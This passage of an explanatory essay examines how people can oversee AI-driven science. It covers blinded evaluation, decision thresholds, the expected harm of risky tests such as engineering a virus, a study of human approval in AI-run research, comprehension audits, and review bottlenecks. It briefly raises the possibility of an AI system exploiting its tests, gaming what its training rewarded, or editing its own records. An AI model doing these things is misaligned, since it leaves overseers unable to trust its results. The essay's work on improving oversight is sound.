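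The people who judge the laboratory's results should not know which compounds the network favoured and which came from the lottery. This matters most where results need interpretation, as A-Lab's X-ray measurements did. Another laboratory with no stake in the result should try to reproduce important findings, preferably with a different kind of experiment, because useless compounds that glow would pass the same experiment again. Zitnik (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, suggests that scientists choose the experiments while AI keeps a record linking each result to the hypothesis behind it. This would spare scientists much of the paperwork, but the system should not be able to edit the record afterwards.

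### From testing to believing to acting

A compound that clears the 15% threshold is worth testing, but the laboratory can't yet assume that it works. Suppose that compound 3 starts with a 20% chance of working and that the laboratory wants to be 95% sure before it treats the claim as true. Passing one test raises the probability to 80%, which is high enough to justify another test but still below 95%. Passing a second, independent test raises it to 98%. The laboratory can then accept that compound 3 kills the bacterium in a dish, though it still has to test whether the compound is safe for patients.

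The threshold for acting depends on the stakes. Let *B* be the benefit of acting on a true hypothesis and *H* the harm of acting on a false one, both compared with doing nothing. Acting is worthwhile when *p* · *B* exceeds (1 − *p*) · *H*, which means that

*p* > *H* / (*B* + *H*)

If a patient with a mild infection already has a drug that works, a new compound might offer a benefit of 1 if it works and a harm of 19 if it doesn't, so a doctor should be at least 95% sure it works before prescribing it. If the patient is dying and has no other option, the benefit might be 10 and the harm 1, which lowers the threshold to 9%. The food regulator's threshold could also be 9%, if banning a harmless preservative would do a tenth as much harm as banning a dangerous one would prevent. A warning that is 22% likely to be true would then justify a ban, even though it is probably false.

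People will disagree about *B* and *H*, and an AI system's record of accurate predictions does not qualify it to settle such disagreements. An overseer can sometimes reduce *H* by choosing an action that is easy to reverse. The regulator might suspend sales for a year while it pays for better studies.

### Tests that can do harm

Some tests could harm people outside the laboratory. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* counts safety and environmental risk among the costs of an experiment, along with scarce samples and time on equipment. If a test has a probability *q* of causing an accident with harm *D*, the overseer should add *q* · *D* to the cost of the test.

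Suppose an AI system proposes that a certain mutation would make a virus spread more easily, and testing this means making the virus. If the chance of an accident is one in 1,000 and the harm would be 10,000 units, the expected harm is 10. With the values used above, the expected gain would be only 8 even if the hypothesis were certain to be true, so no value of *p*, and therefore no track record, could justify the test. A good record might even be a reason not to run it, because it makes the hypothesis more likely to be true, and the virus is most dangerous if the hypothesis is true.

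Few laboratories have had enough accidents to measure *q*, and a scientist who wants to run an experiment will be tempted to guess low. The overseer should therefore set limits on dangerous tests before seeing any hypothesis, and should include people from outside the laboratory in that decision. Researchers might be able to answer part of the question safely by using a computer simulation or a harmless relative of the virus.

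An irreversible test, such as releasing genetically modified insects into the wild, needs more caution because scientists can't correct a mistake by running another experiment, as they usually do. Before such a test, it is worth spending much more time understanding why the hypothesis should be true and what could go wrong.

### Whether human review catches errors

All of this advice depends on human decisions improving the outcome. Zhu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need*, tested whether they do in 280 AI-assisted social science studies, all using Claude Sonnet 4.6. In one set-up, AI agents did everything from choosing a question to writing the paper. In the other, agents did the reasoning and writing, fixed code handled the data and statistics, and a person had to approve the research question, the method for separating cause from coincidence, and publication.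 The person made the first two decisions before seeing the final results.

The main experiment produced 100 studies with each set-up. Three experts looked for serious defects without knowing which set-up had produced each study. By their ratings, 72% of the unsupervised studies failed, compared with 16% of the supervised ones. The largest improvement, from 88% to 16%, was on population registers from China's Qing dynasty, which rarely appear in published research. This suggests supervision helps most with unfamiliar material, though four datasets are too few to establish it.

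The 16% figure makes the supervised research look better than it was, because Zhu and colleagues counted it as a success for the process when the person spotted a flaw and refused to approve a study. In one such case, the AI system proposed measuring how a rural health-insurance scheme affected inflammation by comparing country people with city people. The two groups were already diverging before the scheme began. AI reviewers understated the problem at first, and the person eventually blocked publication.

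In 35 of the 100 supervised studies, the method for establishing cause and effect was inadequate. Blocking such a study was right, but the research had still failed. Supervision therefore worked partly by stopping bad studies rather than improving them. A reviewer who rejected every study would have had a failure rate of zero, so an overseer also needs to know how many sound studies the reviewers blocked.

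A further 80 runs separated the effect of the human decisions from that of the fixed code. Each figure is the failure rate in 20 runs:

| | With human approval | Without human approval |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed code | 20% | 35% |
| AI-written code | 45% | 70% |

Of the 40 runs with human approval, 13 failed, compared with 21 of the 40 without it, a difference that could plausibly be due to chance. The evidence that fixed code helps is stronger, since 11 of the 40 runs with it failed, compared with 23 of the 40 without it. A laboratory might therefore gain at least as much from having fixed code handle the data instead of the language model as from adding another human approval step.

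### Auditing what people understand

Approval is worth little if the person who gives it doesn't understand the work. Bodkin and colleagues found indirect signs that approval without understanding is becoming more common in open-source AI projects. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, regular contributors' code output rose by a median of 183%. Over the same period, human reviewers' comments per 1,000 lines fell to 36% of their earlier level for code with traces of AI use, and to 46% for other code. Fewer comments could also mean that the code has improved, so the decline is weak evidence of carelessness.

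One proposed remedy for leading AI companies, published in October 2026, is the comprehension audit. Independent auditors would pick an experiment, a component or a change to a system, study it, and call the team responsible to a short-notice meeting of about 90 minutes. Without using AI, the team would have to explain the design, how the software behaves and why they made their main decisions. If they failed, the company would have to pause any release that depended on the work until they could explain it. Repeated failures would suspend the unit's authority to release anything.

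The audits would not require anyone to explain why a trained model behaves as it does, because the whole field lacks that understanding. Auditors visiting the laboratory would ask how its experiment works, how many compounds it tested and what could make a useless compound pass, but not why the network ranked compound number 3 above number 60. This limit is reasonable because people can fully answer questions about the test even when they know little about the intuition behind the hypothesis.

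Auditors would choose some pieces of work because they looked risky and others at random. If 25% of a company's work would fail an audit, 17 random audits would have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If only 5% would fail, it would take 90 random audits to have the same chance. Seventeen passes in a row would rule out only failure rates above about 16%, at 95% confidence.

Bodkin and colleagues estimate that a trial with 22 audits would occupy two auditors for three months, taking about 1,000 hours of their time and 150 hours of the company's, not counting set-up. At roughly 45 auditor hours each, audits would take far too long to run on every compound on a list, but would be practical for a method that a whole company relies on. The researchers have not yet tried the idea at a leading AI company. They acknowledge that auditors who depend on the company for money or access might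 hesitate to fail it.

### More output than anyone can review

Reviewers' time is already scarce. *AI Scientist Mission Control (AIMC)* (Pal and Mueller, 2026) studied the output of FARS, an autonomous system that wrote more than 166 papers, about one every two and a half hours. An automated reviewer gave about three-quarters of the first 103 papers scores between 5 and 6, so the scores were little help in deciding which to read. Pal and Mueller built a tool that maps the papers by topic, novelty and recurring weaknesses so that people can choose what to examine. The tool does not check whether the papers' claims are true.

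More computing power does not remove this limit. *NOVA* (2026) uses a simple cost model to show that when checking a result takes far more resources than generating it, the rate of discovery depends mainly on how much people can check. *Scaling Science* (2026) warns that generating hypotheses faster without running more experiments may just leave a growing number of them without proper tests.

The server arXiv, where scientists post papers before peer review, responded to a similar problem on October 1, 2026 by limiting each submitter to two new papers a month. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, called the limit a stopgap. In September, arXiv had received 40,363 submissions, about twice as many as two years earlier, which generated almost 9,000 support tickets for its staff and volunteer moderators. Submissions rose again in October, to a record 42,152, according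 to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026).

Avasthi (2026) objects that the cap makes the amount of science on record depend on moderators' time rather than on how much science people do. Even rejected papers count towards an author's limit. The complaint is fair, because the cap treats a careful researcher's third paper like anyone else's. But moderators can't test the claims in 40,000 papers a month, and they have no quick and reliable measure of which ones deserve attention.

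Overseers cannot yet rely on automated selection to decide which hypotheses to test. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) cites a test in which ranking hypotheses by a model's confidence worked better than asking a language model to judge them, but was still far from reliable. A laboratory is in a better position to choose than arXiv because it can measure how often each source's hypotheses hold up and run more tests on those from the better sources.

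An overseer could also use AI judges for part of the checking. *Human-AI-Powered Hypothesis Testing* (Ham, 2026) describes a procedure that sends some items to a cheap AI judge and others to a person, and has a person recheck the AI's verdict when this is worth the cost. It stops once there is enough evidence to meet error limits set in advance. If the AI judge is unfamiliar, people must first judge a sample of the same items as the AI to estimate how often it is wrong. In numerical tests, the procedure saved the most when the AI judgments were cheap and the human checks added useful information.

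### Which steps each view would accept

All four views can accept the lottery, recorded predictions, literature searches, blinding and independent replication, because these make the tests and the records more reliable. They differ more over what an overseer may do with the results:

| Step | Only the test matters | A track record is enough | Reasons must be understood | Incentives must be checked |
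|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test compound 3 because it ranks high | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the test is cheap and safe | Yes, if the system can't exploit the test |
| Use the system's hit rate as *p* | No, assume a low rate and test more | Yes | Yes, to choose tests | Only for claims like those people have checked |
| Believe a claim after blinded, independent replication | Yes | Yes | Yes, but this doesn't explain it | Yes |
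| Believe an untested prediction | No | Yes, if it resembles tested cases | No | Only if training rewarded accuracy on such cases |
| Act before a decisive test | Gives no answer | Yes, if the record and the stakes justify it | Only with reasons people can follow | Only after checking what training rewarded |

An overseer who wants reasons would use comprehension audits most, while one worried about incentives would add a critic, as in debate, before relying on a persuasive rationale.

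An overseer can rely on different views for different decisions. When a test is cheap and safe, the overseer can follow the most permissive answer in the table, because doing so does little harm if that answer is wrong. When a mistake would be irreversible, the overseer should meet the conditions of every view that gives an answer. If that is impossible, the overseer should wait, provided waiting does less harm than acting.
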